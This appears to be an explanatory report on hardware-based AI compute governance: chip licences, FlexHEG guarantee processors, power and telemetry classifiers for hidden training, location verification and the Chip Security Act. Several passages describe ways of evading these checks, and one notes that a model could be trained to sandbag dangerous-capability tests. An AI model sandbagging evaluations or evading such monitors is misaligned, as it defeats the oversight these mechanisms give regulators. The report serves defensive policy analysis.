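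One variant uses no cryptography. The factory writes 10,000 secret bits into the block and gives the authoriser a copy. Each nonce specifies 50 positions, and the correct reply is the bits stored there. Each reply reveals part of the secret, so these blocks would need licences only about once a month. Petrie allows for 100 licences over five years, which would reveal at most 5,000 bits, or half the secret. An attacker who had recorded every reply would know about 25 of the 50 bits in the next one. Guessing the rest would take roughly 2<sup>25</sup>, or 34 million, attempts, which would last about a year if the block imposes a one-second delay on each.

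### The numbers

A compact circuit for checking signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors a gate that makes 36,000, which Petrie rounds up to 40,000 transistors for a whole block. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up

10,000 × 40,000 ÷ 80,000,000,000 = 0.005

or 0.5% of the chip. The sum uses transistors as a stand-in for area and leaves out the circuits that carry nonces and licences around the chip. Petrie also concedes that thousands of extra blocks could complicate the layout even if they take up little room.

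The nonces have to be long enough that an old licence never fits a new nonce by luck. Petrie assumes a million chips with 1,000 blocks each, two licences per block per day, and five years of use:

1,000 × 1,000,000 × 2 × 365 × 5 = 3.65 × 10<sup>12</sup> licences

The paper's figure is 36 × 10<sup>12</sup>, which is ten times too high for these assumptions, though it would be right for 10,000 blocks on each chip. There are 2<sup>128</sup>, or about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup>, possible nonces, so the chance that a new nonce matches an earlier one is about 10<sup>−26</sup>, rather than the paper's 10<sup>−25</sup>. Petrie's conclusion holds with either figure. A block that drew a million new nonces every second would need about three trillion years to produce a match. This assumes that the nonces are properly random, which is hard to verify, and that is one reason to include some blocks that don't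 rely on random numbers.

The same assumptions imply two billion licences a day, or about 23,000 signatures a second. The authoriser would have to produce these signatures with keys that Petrie wants to keep in specially secured hardware and perhaps divide among several parties. Longer-lasting licences would reduce the load, but chips would also keep running for longer after the authoriser stopped issuing licences.

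### From the last licence to the halt

Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that an honest owner has time to repair a broken connection. Suppose a company abroad has bought several thousand chips with embedded blocks, and each licence covers three days of full use. The chips load their licences on Monday morning. That afternoon, the authoriser learns that the company has handed its data centre to a buyer that export controls were meant to exclude. The authoriser can withhold further licences by leaving the next batch of nonces unsigned, without contacting the data centre.

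The new operator can carry on at full speed until Thursday. Each block counts its own operations, so blocks in the busiest parts of the chip should use up their allowance first. After that, the chip's results are likely to be wrong or incomplete, even though other blocks have some allowance left. The chip still has power and can send out nonces, but it receives no licences in return. If the operator uses the chips lightly, they will last beyond Thursday, because the allowance measures work and not time, but the operator still gets no more than three days' worth of full-speed work out of them.

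A thief who carries a chip away has to unplug it, which wipes its allowance. When the chip restarts, its blocks issue new nonces that nobody will sign, so it does no work in its new location. A thief could get more use out of a chip with Petrie's firmware design. Unplugging that chip loses the rest of the current licence, but any unused licences stored on it still match its device ID and would still work.

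In both designs, the authoriser has to find out that something is wrong before it will withhold licences. A smuggler could apply for licences under a false name, through a company that looks legitimate. For the firmware design, Petrie relies partly on inspections. If an inspector finds that chips are missing, the regulator stops issuing licences for their device IDs. The embedded design seems weaker here, because a random nonce doesn't show which chip produced it or where that chip is, and the block has no secret key to identify itself with. The authoriser could limit how many licences each customer gets, but it would need other evidence that the nonces come from the chips it approved.

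Nvidia's current approach to smuggling concentrates on locating its chips rather than on chip licences. Udinmwen (2026), in *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, reports that the company is requiring cloud operators outside the United States to run its Fleet Intelligence verification tool and will send inspectors to check sites in person.

### What anyone has built

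Nobody appears to have built Petrie's embedded off-switch. The 2025 paper that proposed it reports no chip, simulation or test. In April 2026, Ansari rated hardware off-switches as "requires R&D", meaning they are technically plausible but lack a working prototype.

Putting the blocks into a commercial AI chip would require its designer's support, and Nvidia, the dominant designer, is opposed. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, on Nvidia's blog, Reber writes that the company's processors "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", and points out that hospital scanners and air-traffic radar systems use these processors. The proposals are narrower than this suggests, since CNAS would apply licences mainly to data-centre AI chips. Nvidia has since developed Sentry, which the press has described as a kill switch, though it acts on AI agents and does not license the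 chip. Lacsina writes in *Nvidia builds hardware ‘kill switch’ to stop AI agents that go rogue* that Sentry can quarantine an agent within milliseconds of the agent crossing a security boundary.

*WADJET* (El-Hadedy, 2026) describes the closest thing to a prototype, which works on a much smaller scale. It places a gate in front of an AI accelerator on an FPGA, a type of chip whose circuits engineers can rearrange after manufacture. Software normally starts a job on such an accelerator by writing settings one at a time, and the accelerator runs whatever it has received. The gate holds the settings back until it has checked the whole job. A separate circuit board must have approved exactly that job, and the job's sequence number must be higher than any the gate has accepted, so each approval works only once.

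El-Hadedy tested the gate with a language model running on the accelerator. The gate released all 21,000 approved jobs and none of the 14,700 that were altered or repeated. The check delayed the start of each job by about ten microseconds. One pass through the model takes 210 jobs, so the total delay is about two milliseconds per pass.

Like Petrie, El-Hadedy treats the software that operates the accelerator as untrustworthy, and no new job can start once the approvals stop. The experiment gives some evidence that hardware can require fresh permission for AI work without slowing it much. But it uses a single gate with a secret key inside. El-Hadedy doesn't consider physical attacks and assumes that untrusted software can't reset or reconfigure the chip. Petrie would use thousands of blocks to resist an attacker with physical access, but nobody has tested whether they would do so.

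### What a chip licence cannot control

A chip licence permits a set amount of work of any kind. The blocks count operations the same way whether the chip is training a model to read X-rays or to design toxins, and either job stops when the allowance runs out. For the firmware design, Petrie chose a plain on/off control because it would be quicker to deploy. A regulator could ask applicants how they intend to use their chips, but the exchange of licences would not show whether they had told the truth.

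Licences can still restrict very large jobs, because these need many renewals. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* describes the licence as a budget of arithmetic operations, so that training above a certain scale requires fresh approval. A training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the threshold in California's failed shutdown bill, would take 10<sup>7</sup> seconds, or 116 days, on 10,000 chips running at a full speed of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second each. If a licence covers 500,000 seconds, as Petrie's example does at 2 gigahertz, every chip would need 20 of them. A regulator who became alarmed halfway through could stop the run within six days, provided that the owner had no licences in reserve. Using a finished model takes far less computing, so someone with a harmful purpose might achieve it before the current licence ran out.

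A licence also cannot recall model weights. An operator who expects no more licences can copy the weights to chips without a licence check, and many of those chips will stay in use for years after any new design reaches the market.

Petrie suggests that later versions of the blocks could allow only particular model weights or approved kinds of work. To do that, a chip would need a way to identify what it is running, which the current design doesn't have.

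## Can a chip enforce rules about what it is used for?

A chip licence applies equally to training a model to read X-rays and training one to design toxins. A chip could allow the first and refuse the second only if its own activity differed between the two. In hardware, both are long runs of multiplication on blocks of numbers, with data moving between the chip, its memory and other chips. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a model that searches software for security holes. The computation is the same whether the user wants to repair the holes or exploit them.

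Published proposals concentrate on differences in chip use that can be detected technically: whether a chip is training a model or running a finished one, how much computing has gone into a model, which weights a chip has loaded, and how many chips are working together. Some of these can't be detected by looking at a single chip. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, point out that each chip in a large job may appear to be doing ordinary matrix multiplication, so a checker also has to follow the data as it moves between chips.

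### Recognising training from outside the chip

In a training step, a chip runs data forward through the model, works backward to find how each weight should change, and then updates the weights. Inference needs only the forward pass. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, tested whether this difference shows in the electricity a chip draws. They clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and made five-second recordings at ten million readings a second. The chip trained and ran 17 open-weight models with 4 to 21 billion weights each, and did 25 kinds of non-AI work. From these 930 recordings they built a classifier that sorts recordings into training, inference or other work. It was right 97% of the time on models they had left out of its training. The weight update was the easiest part to recognise because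 it causes a brief, deep dip in power.

Gargiulo and Kulp then tried to fool their own classifier by disguising training as inference in four ways. They tested it on each disguise after training it on the other three. It detected at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises, but only 48% to 88% under the hardest, which hid small updates to a small part of the model among a lot of ordinary inference. Adding a rule that looks for the dip in power raised this to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%. These results are good, but they come from one chip and four disguises, and a determined operator would presumably try others.

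Nvidia's chips also report their own power use, temperature and activity. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, built a classifier that uses nine of these readings, taken once a second, to detect hidden training. Collecting them doesn't measurably slow the chip. According to Gargiulo and Kulp, the classifier's accuracy averaged 98.2% across twenty families of methods for disguising training, but fell to 42.6% on the hardest. The larger problem is that the operator controls the software that collects the readings and could invent figures or replay old ones. An outside probe avoids this, but an inspector has to install it in the operator's building and guard it. Either method can only raise an alarm, so someone still has to stop the training.

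### FlexHEG: a second processor to check the first

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, is the most developed proposal for a chip that would also block forbidden work. David Dalrymple of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency came up with the concept. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) requires that nobody be able to bypass the check without permanently ruining the chip, even by sophisticated physical tampering. It also requires that the people in charge of the rules be able to change them without changing the hardware.

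The rules run on a guarantee processor, a small general-purpose computer beside the AI chip, so adding a rule only takes new software. Petrie and Aarne would like it to have about 0.5% of the computing power of Blackwell, a more recent Nvidia chip, which is enough to recheck the work of one of Blackwell's 192 computing units. Because the processor is small and simple, its makers could publish the whole design without giving away the AI chip's trade secrets, and outsiders could compare the design with scans of randomly chosen processors. Another option is to fit three processors from different manufacturers and let any two outvote the third.

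A secure enclosure surrounds the AI chip, its memory and the guarantee processor. One design embeds a conductive mesh in the walls. Cutting or drilling changes the mesh's electrical properties, which causes the system to wipe its keys or disable the chip. A battery keeps the sensors working when the power is off. An enclosure that only leaves evidence of tampering, without responding to it, may be enough for visiting inspectors to verify what an owner has done, but it can't enforce a rule on an owner who is willing to break it openly.

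AI chips are awkward to keep in a sealed box because they run hot and often fail. A Blackwell chip can give off up to 1,200 watts of heat, which has to escape through the walls of the box. Petrie and Aarne cite a Meta training run on 16,000 chips that was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, with confirmed hardware problems causing 78% of the unexpected interruptions. A box for a whole rack is easier to design than one for each chip, but if a single part fails, nobody may open the box to replace it.

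### The interlock and the encrypted cluster

A guarantee processor that only receives reports about the AI chip has the same weakness as Nvidia's counters. Petrie and Aarne's preferred design puts a component called an interlock on the AI chip's data path, so all data and instructions must pass through it. The guarantee processor can then inspect and hold back what goes in and out without trusting the AI chip's internal workings.

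The position of the interlock is a compromise. Close to the chip it would carry more of the relevant traffic, but it would also have to work much faster. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting and authenticating data takes about 75 operations per byte. An H100 can do 1.98 × 10<sup>15</sup> simple operations a second, and its direct links to other chips carry 900 gigabytes a second, so protecting those links would take work equal to

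900 × 10<sup>9</sup> × 75 ÷ (1.98 × 10<sup>15</sup>) = 0.034

or about 3% of the chip's capacity. The figure is about 11% for all traffic between the chip and its memory, and 0.5% for the slower connection that leads to the wider network. These are estimates of the arithmetic alone. Ansari notes that the cost of passing all of a chip's traffic through a guarantee processor is still an open engineering question, and that a single such processor is also a single point of failure.

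Rules about large jobs need the guarantee processors to work together. They can do this with encryption, because data encrypted with a device's public key is readable only with the matching private key. Petrie and Aarne describe how a group of chips would form a cluster:

1. The operator declares which chips will send data to which others.
2. Each guarantee processor looks up the public keys of the chips on its list. In a stricter version, it has to ask an outside authority, which approves the connections before it supplies the keys.
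3. It generates a random session key to encrypt its own outgoing data.
4. It sends the session key to each approved recipient, encrypted with that recipient's public key.
5. The recipients recover the session key and use it to read the data that follows.

A chip that isn't on the list can receive the data but can't read it. The guarantee processors therefore have a reliable record of which chips are working together, and under the stricter version, the authority has one too.

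The guarantee processor accepts new rules only if enough of the approved parties have signed them. An owner who dislikes the new rules could choose not to install them, so Petrie and Aarne propose combining updates with chip licences. Each licence would name the oldest acceptable version of the rules, and a chip with an older version would stop working. Petrie and colleagues suggest an update about every three months. Dalrymple (2025), in the conference talk *flexHEG*, wants rules that could change as often as every ten minutes, so that governments could use them in an emergency.

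### Firmware, add-on or built in

Petrie and Aarne compare several ways to add such a system to AI chips. Three of them change the chip's hardware or firmware:

| Version | What changes | Whose help it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | An update makes a processor already in the machine do the checking | The maker of that component, who has to sign the update | It relies on whatever physical security the chip already has, and outsiders can't easily audit it |
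| Retrofitted | Technicians add a separate component, or replace one such as the network card | The data-centre operator, and probably the chip designer | An attacker may find it easier to separate from the AI chip |
| Integrated | The AI chip or its circuit board includes the guarantee processor | The AI chip designer | It takes longest to arrive and leaves out every chip already made |

Firmware may be more promising than it sounds, because Nvidia's AI chips reportedly already contain 10 to 40 small processors, one of which has access to everything on the chip. Among retrofits, Petrie and Aarne favour the network card, which sits between the server and the rest of the cluster and can read the AI chip's memory. Amazon already uses its own network cards as a security boundary.

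Building the guarantee processor into the AI chip is the most secure option, since an attacker would have to tamper with signals inside the chip. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) nevertheless favors a separate processor, because a foreign government could audit it more easily than one built into a secret chip design. But someone could divert AI chips from the factory before the processors are attached, unless each chip works only with its own processor.

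### A cap on training, from the count to the refusal

Suppose a rule bans using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train a model. Enforcing it starts with counting each chip's operations. Petrie and Aarne assume the interlock can do this, perhaps from the chip's built-in counters, the programs sent to it or its power use. This is a large assumption. Ansari lists on-chip metering among the mechanisms that still lack a working prototype.

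The next step is to add up the counts across the cluster, and a simple running total would go wrong. Say chip A does 2,000 operations and sends its result to chip B, which does 1,000 more and sends the result back with a total of 3,000. If A adds this to its own 2,000, it gets 5,000, although the two chips have done only 3,000 between them. Petrie and Aarne avoid the error by keeping a separate entry for every chip that has contributed:

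1. Each chip switches off and on again to clear its memory, and its interlock starts a new session with a count of zero.
2. The count rises as the chip works.
3. Whenever the chip sends data to another chip, its interlock attaches its whole log.
4. The receiving interlock adds any sessions that are new to it. For a session already in its log, it keeps the higher of the two counts.

The computing behind any piece of data is then the sum of the entries in its log. In the example, A's log has 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for B, which gives the correct 3,000. A log with a million entries takes about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes that chips in a cluster routinely exchange.

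Suppose two groups of chips have each trained a version of a model, and the operator wants to merge them. One version took 7 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train and the other took 6 × 10<sup>25</sup>, including 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> from early work that both versions share. Counting the shared work once, the merged model would have a total of 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which is over the cap. In the 2024 design, the AI chip can execute only instructions that the guarantee processor has marked as permitted. The processor doesn't mark the merge as permitted, so the chip doesn't carry it out. An owner the authorities trust could hold a licence for a higher limit.

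An operator might try to evade the count by saving a half-trained model and loading it later as if it were fresh training data. To prevent this, either an auditor must confirm where data from outside the cluster came from, or the chips must wait a long time before using it. With a cap of 10<sup>26</sup> operations and a delay of three months, a model that needs 10<sup>27</sup> would take ten runs. Petrie and Aarne put the total delay at 30 months or more, though it would be 27 months if the first run starts without a delay.

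Splitting a system into parts is harder to prevent. A developer could train several models separately, each below the cap, and then send every question to whichever model handles it best. The models exchange almost nothing during training, so their logs never combine. Petrie and colleagues expect such a system to perform worse than a single large model, and suggest setting the cap low enough to account for it. They suggest the same precaution for weights that leave the protected chips unencrypted, since someone could train them further on ordinary chips.

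### Allowing only models that have passed a test

A cap requires no judgement about what a model can do. Suppose the rule is instead that chips may run only models that have passed an evaluation for dangerous capabilities. The guarantee processor would need evidence that:

- the approved test ran in full on exactly these weights;
- nobody has trained the weights further since then;
- the model did its best on the test;
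- any safeguards that were active during the test are still active.

Digital fingerprints can deal with much of this. A tester could sign a certificate containing the fingerprint of the weights, and the chip could check that fingerprint against the weights it is about to run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes certificates in which the operator declares whether a job is training or inference and where in memory the weights and data will be. Software on the machine then checks properties such as the results of safety evaluations. Operators could hide a job by deleting its certificate, so the verifier also has to account for the rest of the chips' time. One method is to compare the total computing in all the declared jobs with what the data centre could have done.

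The declarations could also be false, so Petrie and Aarne would have the developer declare each operation as the chip performs it, and have the guarantee processor recompute a random sample of the results. They estimate that this would generate about 10 kilobytes of records a second for each chip. A cluster of 100,000 chips would produce a gigabyte a second, too much for each guarantee processor to store, so the processors would have to share the analysis. They consider this the most valuable part of FlexHEG to develop, but say it needs significant research first.

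A developer could train a model to underperform on tests of dangerous capabilities, and every signature would still be valid. Keeping the questions secret would help, and secure hardware could do this while also hiding the model from the tester. According to Petrie and colleagues, researchers have already built a prototype of such testing on existing confidential-computing hardware, but designing evaluations that withstand deliberate underperformance remains a very difficult open problem.

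If a reliable test existed, enforcing the result would be fairly simple. In Dalrymple's version, the weights of a large model stay encrypted during training, and the hardware releases them only after the model passes. The same hardware could first run another AI system that looks for ways to attack the model.

Dalrymple originally hoped that chips could check every rule themselves and report nothing. Petrie and colleagues, who include Dalrymple, later concluded that this was probably infeasible, at least for early versions. Malicious intent isn't visible on a chip, and there are many safety properties that nobody can yet define precisely enough for a chip to check. Authorities would therefore need some information from owners, and probably occasional inspections. Inspections would require a register of who has the chips and where they are.

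### What today's chips can already prove

Some of the parts needed for this are already on sale. According to Ansari, Nvidia fuses keys into the H100 at manufacture, and the chip can produce attestation reports. It also supports confidential computing, which runs a job in a protected area that the machine's operating system and administrators can't read.

Petrie and Aarne report that two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, are working to extend attestation into a record of how a developer trained a model. In EQTY Lab's approach, the hardware keys sign the first software the machine loads and a temporary key. The temporary key then signs the code and data that follow. An auditor with the full logs can check them against the signatures. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) adds that current hardware can protect model weights without a special governance chip, but accepts that most hardware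 does not yet offer full chip-level governance.

The signatures cover only work that the operator chose to run this way. The operator can run different software on the same chips the next day and leave no record. Petrie and Aarne suggest adding some enforcement without new hardware by making each chip's next licence conditional on an acceptable record of what the chip did under the last one. An operator who stopped providing records would then run out of licences.

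Training a leading model takes thousands of chips. In April 2025, Petrie and colleagues wrote that confidential computing on AI chips did not yet support jobs that run on several chips at once, though Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would. Nvidia didn't claim that its version could resist sophisticated physical tampering, and researchers have repeatedly found flaws in SGX, an older Intel system of the same kind. Ansari concludes that protected execution on AI chips still needs research and development for use in AI governance.

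### Limiting the connections between chips

A cruder approach limits how many chips can work together, whatever they are computing. Ansari traces one version to a US Commerce Department request for comments. Chips in an approved group could communicate at full speed, but traffic with any chip outside the group would have to stay below one gigabyte a second. RAND's version, Fixed Set, works in much the same way.

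The direct links on an H100 are 900 times faster than the restricted speed. Updates for a model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, total 140 gigabytes. Sending them would take about 0.16 seconds over one such link and 140 seconds at the restricted speed. A training run that exchanges updates at every step, over many thousands of steps, would run far more slowly.

Developers can respond to limits on connection speed by exchanging updates less often. Ansari reports that startups have already trained models with up to 10 billion weights on machines spread across continents, using ordinary internet connections. Nobody has published an analysis of what limit would stop the largest training runs without hindering legitimate scientific computing. Ansari therefore rates limits built into chips as speculative, and limits imposed through outside network equipment as achievable sooner.

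FlexHEG could enforce a similar limit through its session keys, since a chip can't use data it can't decrypt. Petrie and colleagues see this limit mainly as a minimum guarantee for owners. A chip whose licence or rules had expired could still work in a small cluster with slow outside connections, because a cluster that size couldn't do anything very dangerous.

### From paper to hardware

In August 2024, Petrie and colleagues reported that work had begun on a FlexHEG proof of concept. Each unit would use off-the-shelf parts and cost less than $5,000, mostly for the AI processor. The proof of concept was not intended to meet all the security requirements. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne mentioned a prototype that measures power use at high resolution, but they gave no results. Their interlock, encrypted clusters, method of counting operations and enclosure for AI chips exist only as designs.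 IFP, a Washington think tank, has proposed a three-year programme costing about $30 million to produce a mature prototype, which the chip industry would then have to turn into a product.

El-Hadedy's gate is the closest thing to a working interlock, but it checks only that someone has approved a job, not what the job does. A FlexHEG chip would have to examine the job itself, as the power and telemetry classifiers do, and also be able to stop it, which they can't.

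### Are changeable rules easier to attack?

A fixed rule gives an attacker fairly few targets. Petrie's embedded off-switch, for example, has no software to update. FlexHEG adds a general-purpose processor, much more code and a channel for new rules. Someone who stole enough signing keys could use that channel to remove the rules from every chip, or to impose new ones that stop the chips from working.

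Petrie and Aarne's best answer is that fixed rules can't be repaired without the cooperation of the chips' owners. They consider giving every chip a minimal set of rules that no authority could revoke, so that owners would always have some use of their hardware. But if someone found a security flaw in those rules, the owners who most wanted to exploit it would be the least likely to cooperate in patching it. With updates, the authorities can fix such a flaw, and can also adjust a cap that has become too high or too low.

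They would also make the update channel harder to misuse. Changing a number within an agreed range could take fewer signatures than replacing the whole system, and anyone could read the published code. Dalrymple argues that mathematical proof can rid software of exploitable bugs entirely, and cites a US military research project that ran from 2013 to 2017. He is less certain that anyone can secure the hardware against physical and electromagnetic attacks.

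None of this protects owners if the people with the keys agree to misuse them. Dalrymple wants chips to accept updates that permanently rule out certain future rules, such as secret reporting to the authorities. Petrie and colleagues think this is most likely infeasible in early versions. Engineers would have to define terms such as "backdoor" and "kill switch" precisely enough for a chip to recognise them in a proposed update, and write the definitions into a layer of firmware that nobody could ever change, even to correct a mistake.

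## Can AI chips be located after they are sold?

An authoriser that suspects a buyer of passing on its AI chips must know which chips have moved before it can stop renewing their licences, and inspectors need an address to visit. In 2025, according to TechSpot, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls, had no information about where exported AI chips were.

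Officials who learn that a chip is in Shenzhen, for example, can block further sales to the buyer and investigate whoever shipped it. But the chip will keep working there unless it also needs a licence to run or somebody can seize it.

### The evidence of smuggling

In May 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters there was "no evidence" that anyone was smuggling the company's AI chips to China (The Wire China, *To Track or Not to Track*). That same month, Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) reported that news organisations had documented controlled chips still reaching the country. On December 3, 2026, Huang acknowledged at a Senate hearing that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

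US prosecutors have brought several cases over alleged chip smuggling. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro was indicted for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Pass the Chip Security Act* describes an alleged plot to send China 600 restricted Nvidia chips worth $170 million. That is more than $280,000 each, so the "chips" were probably whole servers. Defendants in a separate case allegedly set up dummy servers in a warehouse and used hair dryers to remove and reattach labels.

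These are allegations, and they can't show how much smuggling there is, because prosecutors know only about the schemes they discover. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) calls smuggling "reportedly widespread" and names Malaysia and Singapore as alleged grey markets for China.

### Timing a chip's reply

The main technical proposal locates a chip by how quickly it answers a message. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a nonce and measures how long the chip takes to return it signed. Because the nonce is new each time, the operator can't prepare the reply in advance.

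No signal can travel faster than light in a vacuum, which covers about 300,000 kilometres a second. The message has to go out and come back, so the server halves the time. If the round trip took 10 milliseconds, the greatest possible distance is

300,000 km/s × 0.010 s ÷ 2 = 1,500 km

Light travels through glass fibre at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, which reduces the maximum distance to about 1,000 km. This lower limit is safe only if the message travelled entirely through ordinary fibre. Radio signals travel through air at almost the full speed of light, so the limit should be 1,500 km if the operator isn't trusted.

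The chip is usually closer than the calculated distance because cables rarely run in a straight line, network equipment adds delay, and the chip needs time to sign its reply. An operator can also delay a reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make the signal arrive early. So a fast reply shows that the chip is near, while a slow one could come from a distant chip, a busy network or a stalling operator.

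If the server is in Singapore, a reply within 10 milliseconds rules out mainland China, which is more than 2,000 km away, but the chip could be in Singapore, Malaysia or much of Indonesia. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, would take at least 17 milliseconds. A server in Hanoi would need a reply in less than a millisecond to rule out China, because the Chinese border is only about 140 km away.

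Additional servers narrow the area. If two servers 1,800 km apart each receive a reply in 10 milliseconds, the chip must be in the overlap between two circles centred on the servers. The overlap is 1,200 km wide and 2,400 km long if signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, or 200 km by about 870 km if they travel at the speed of light in fibre. Neither estimate is precise enough to identify an address.

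Location verification is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to a figure from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites by way of Tech Times. That isn't enough to distinguish neighbouring data centres. Tim Fist, a former engineer cited by TechSpot, expects country-level accuracy, which would often be enough for export controls.

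The method also needs a network connection. If the operator disconnects the chip, the server receives no reply, and the missing reply doesn't show whether someone has smuggled the chip or it has broken down. A reply can be trusted only if the chip's private key has stayed secret, and Voltgrid News relays a warning that well-resourced adversaries could make a chip appear to be in a permitted location.

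### What the Chip Security Act would require

Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act (H.R. 3447) in May 2025 with support from both parties. As introduced, it would have required chipmakers to build location verification into their chips before exporting them. That July, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) added inspections and company declarations as alternatives and extended the first deadline from 180 days to a year. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill on March 26, 2026 (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2026, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*), and The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025) lists the vote as 42–0.

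In June, Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered a revised text for inclusion in the annual defence bill. It covers data-centre AI chips that someone exports from the United States or moves within or between foreign countries. Commerce would have to require a method of checking whether anyone had illegally diverted them to China or another prohibited destination. It could choose from:

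- periodic inspections or inventories at the buyer's approved site;
- periodic declarations that no chips are missing, from an American company, its subsidiary or another body that Commerce considers reliable;
- timed replies to a trusted server, using software or firmware;
- other methods that can show "with significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip.

The declarations, which the bill calls "attestations", come from a company and are unrelated to remote attestation by hardware. Commerce could set different requirements for different regions and buyers, and might never require timed replies. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the bill, has spoken of tagging every exported chip to show which country it goes to, but Huizenga's text doesn't require this.

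Suppose a Malaysian cloud company buys 1,000 chips and secretly sends 300 to Shenzhen. An inspector could discover this by counting, but perhaps not until months later, and the company might put dummy servers in place of the missing chips. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random, so a company could move incriminating equipment before the inspectors arrived. Rehman claims no legal experience, but the bill's wording supports the objection.

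The company could vouch for itself only if Commerce considered it reliable. An American company that vouched for itself would have to keep continuous control of the chips' operation, repair and disposal. With timed replies, the 300 chips would reply too slowly or stop replying, which would identify them to the server but not show that they were in Shenzhen.

Huizenga's text sets these deadlines:

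| Time after the bill becomes law | What Commerce would do | Latest date if it becomes law in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 210 days | Report to Congress on the methods it plans to propose | July 2027 |
| 270 days | Publish draft regulations | September 2027 |
| One year | Issue the final rule and require the methods | December 2027 |
| Two years | Report on possible improvements, then repeat this annually for three years | December 2028 |
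| Two years after the first assessment of improvements | Require the improvements, if it chooses to | December 2030 |

The Commerce Department could act sooner, and Rehman wants the public to press it to do so. Chips inside the United States are exempt. Chips already abroad also seem to be exempt, unless someone moves them again with official approval.

The June text is weaker in two places than the committee's March version, which Rehman quotes. The March version required the methods to verify a chip's whereabouts "to the maximum extent practicable", while the June text requires this only to the extent consistent with Commerce's own recommendations. The March version also required a rule that companies tell BIS whenever a method failed to confirm that a chip was not in a prohibited place. The June text allows Commerce to leave this out. If Commerce does so, the server in the example could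 detect 300 missing chips and the rule would not require anyone to tell BIS.

Both versions would allow, but not require, Commerce to keep a record of every exported chip's location and user. Rehman argues that this record should be compulsory, partly because it could help verify a future treaty.

The bill has also moved away from disabling chips. The July 2025 draft contains wording about studying ways to verify what a chip is computing and to change the functions of illegally acquired chips, but Huizenga's text mentions neither. It says that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a kill switch, a geofencing mechanism (a control tied to a chip's location) or a location check that needs physical changes to hardware. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a draft of the bill as prohibiting features that disable a chip without due process. Huizenga's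 text only limits what this bill orders Commerce to do, without prohibiting those features or changing the department's other export-control powers.

Commerce could waive the requirements if, among other conditions, it found that they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness. It would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification.

The Congressional Budget Office estimated in May that the committee's version would give BIS enough extra work for ten full-time employees, at a cost of $12 million through 2031 (CBO, 2026, *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act*). They would write regulations, process licence applications, find unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. The estimate does not list site inspections, so the CBO seems to assume that companies would carry them out.

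### Where the bill stood in December 2026

As of December 4, 2026, the Chip Security Act was close to passing but not yet law. House and Senate leaders had agreed to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, along with two other bills on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment. Faisal, who relies partly on Bloomberg, reports that the last approval they needed was from Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, and that Scott gave it on December 3. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes a slightly more cautious Politico report, in which Scott "signaled his support".

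By October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed their own version of the defence bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Negotiators had not released the combined text by December 4, and it may differ from Huizenga's amendment on the deadlines or other points. Both chambers still had to pass it and send it to the president. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Act has a much better chance of becoming law as part of the defence bill than on its own.

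### What Nvidia has deployed

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software, introduced in 2025, already does some of what the Act describes. It lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neocloud" providers (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use the tool. The tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, but Nvidia gave no total for comparison.

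EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) describes Fleet Intelligence as software that the cloud provider deploys. The software assesses the GPUs' location from the servers' own readings and communication delays. Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026) adds that the software is free.

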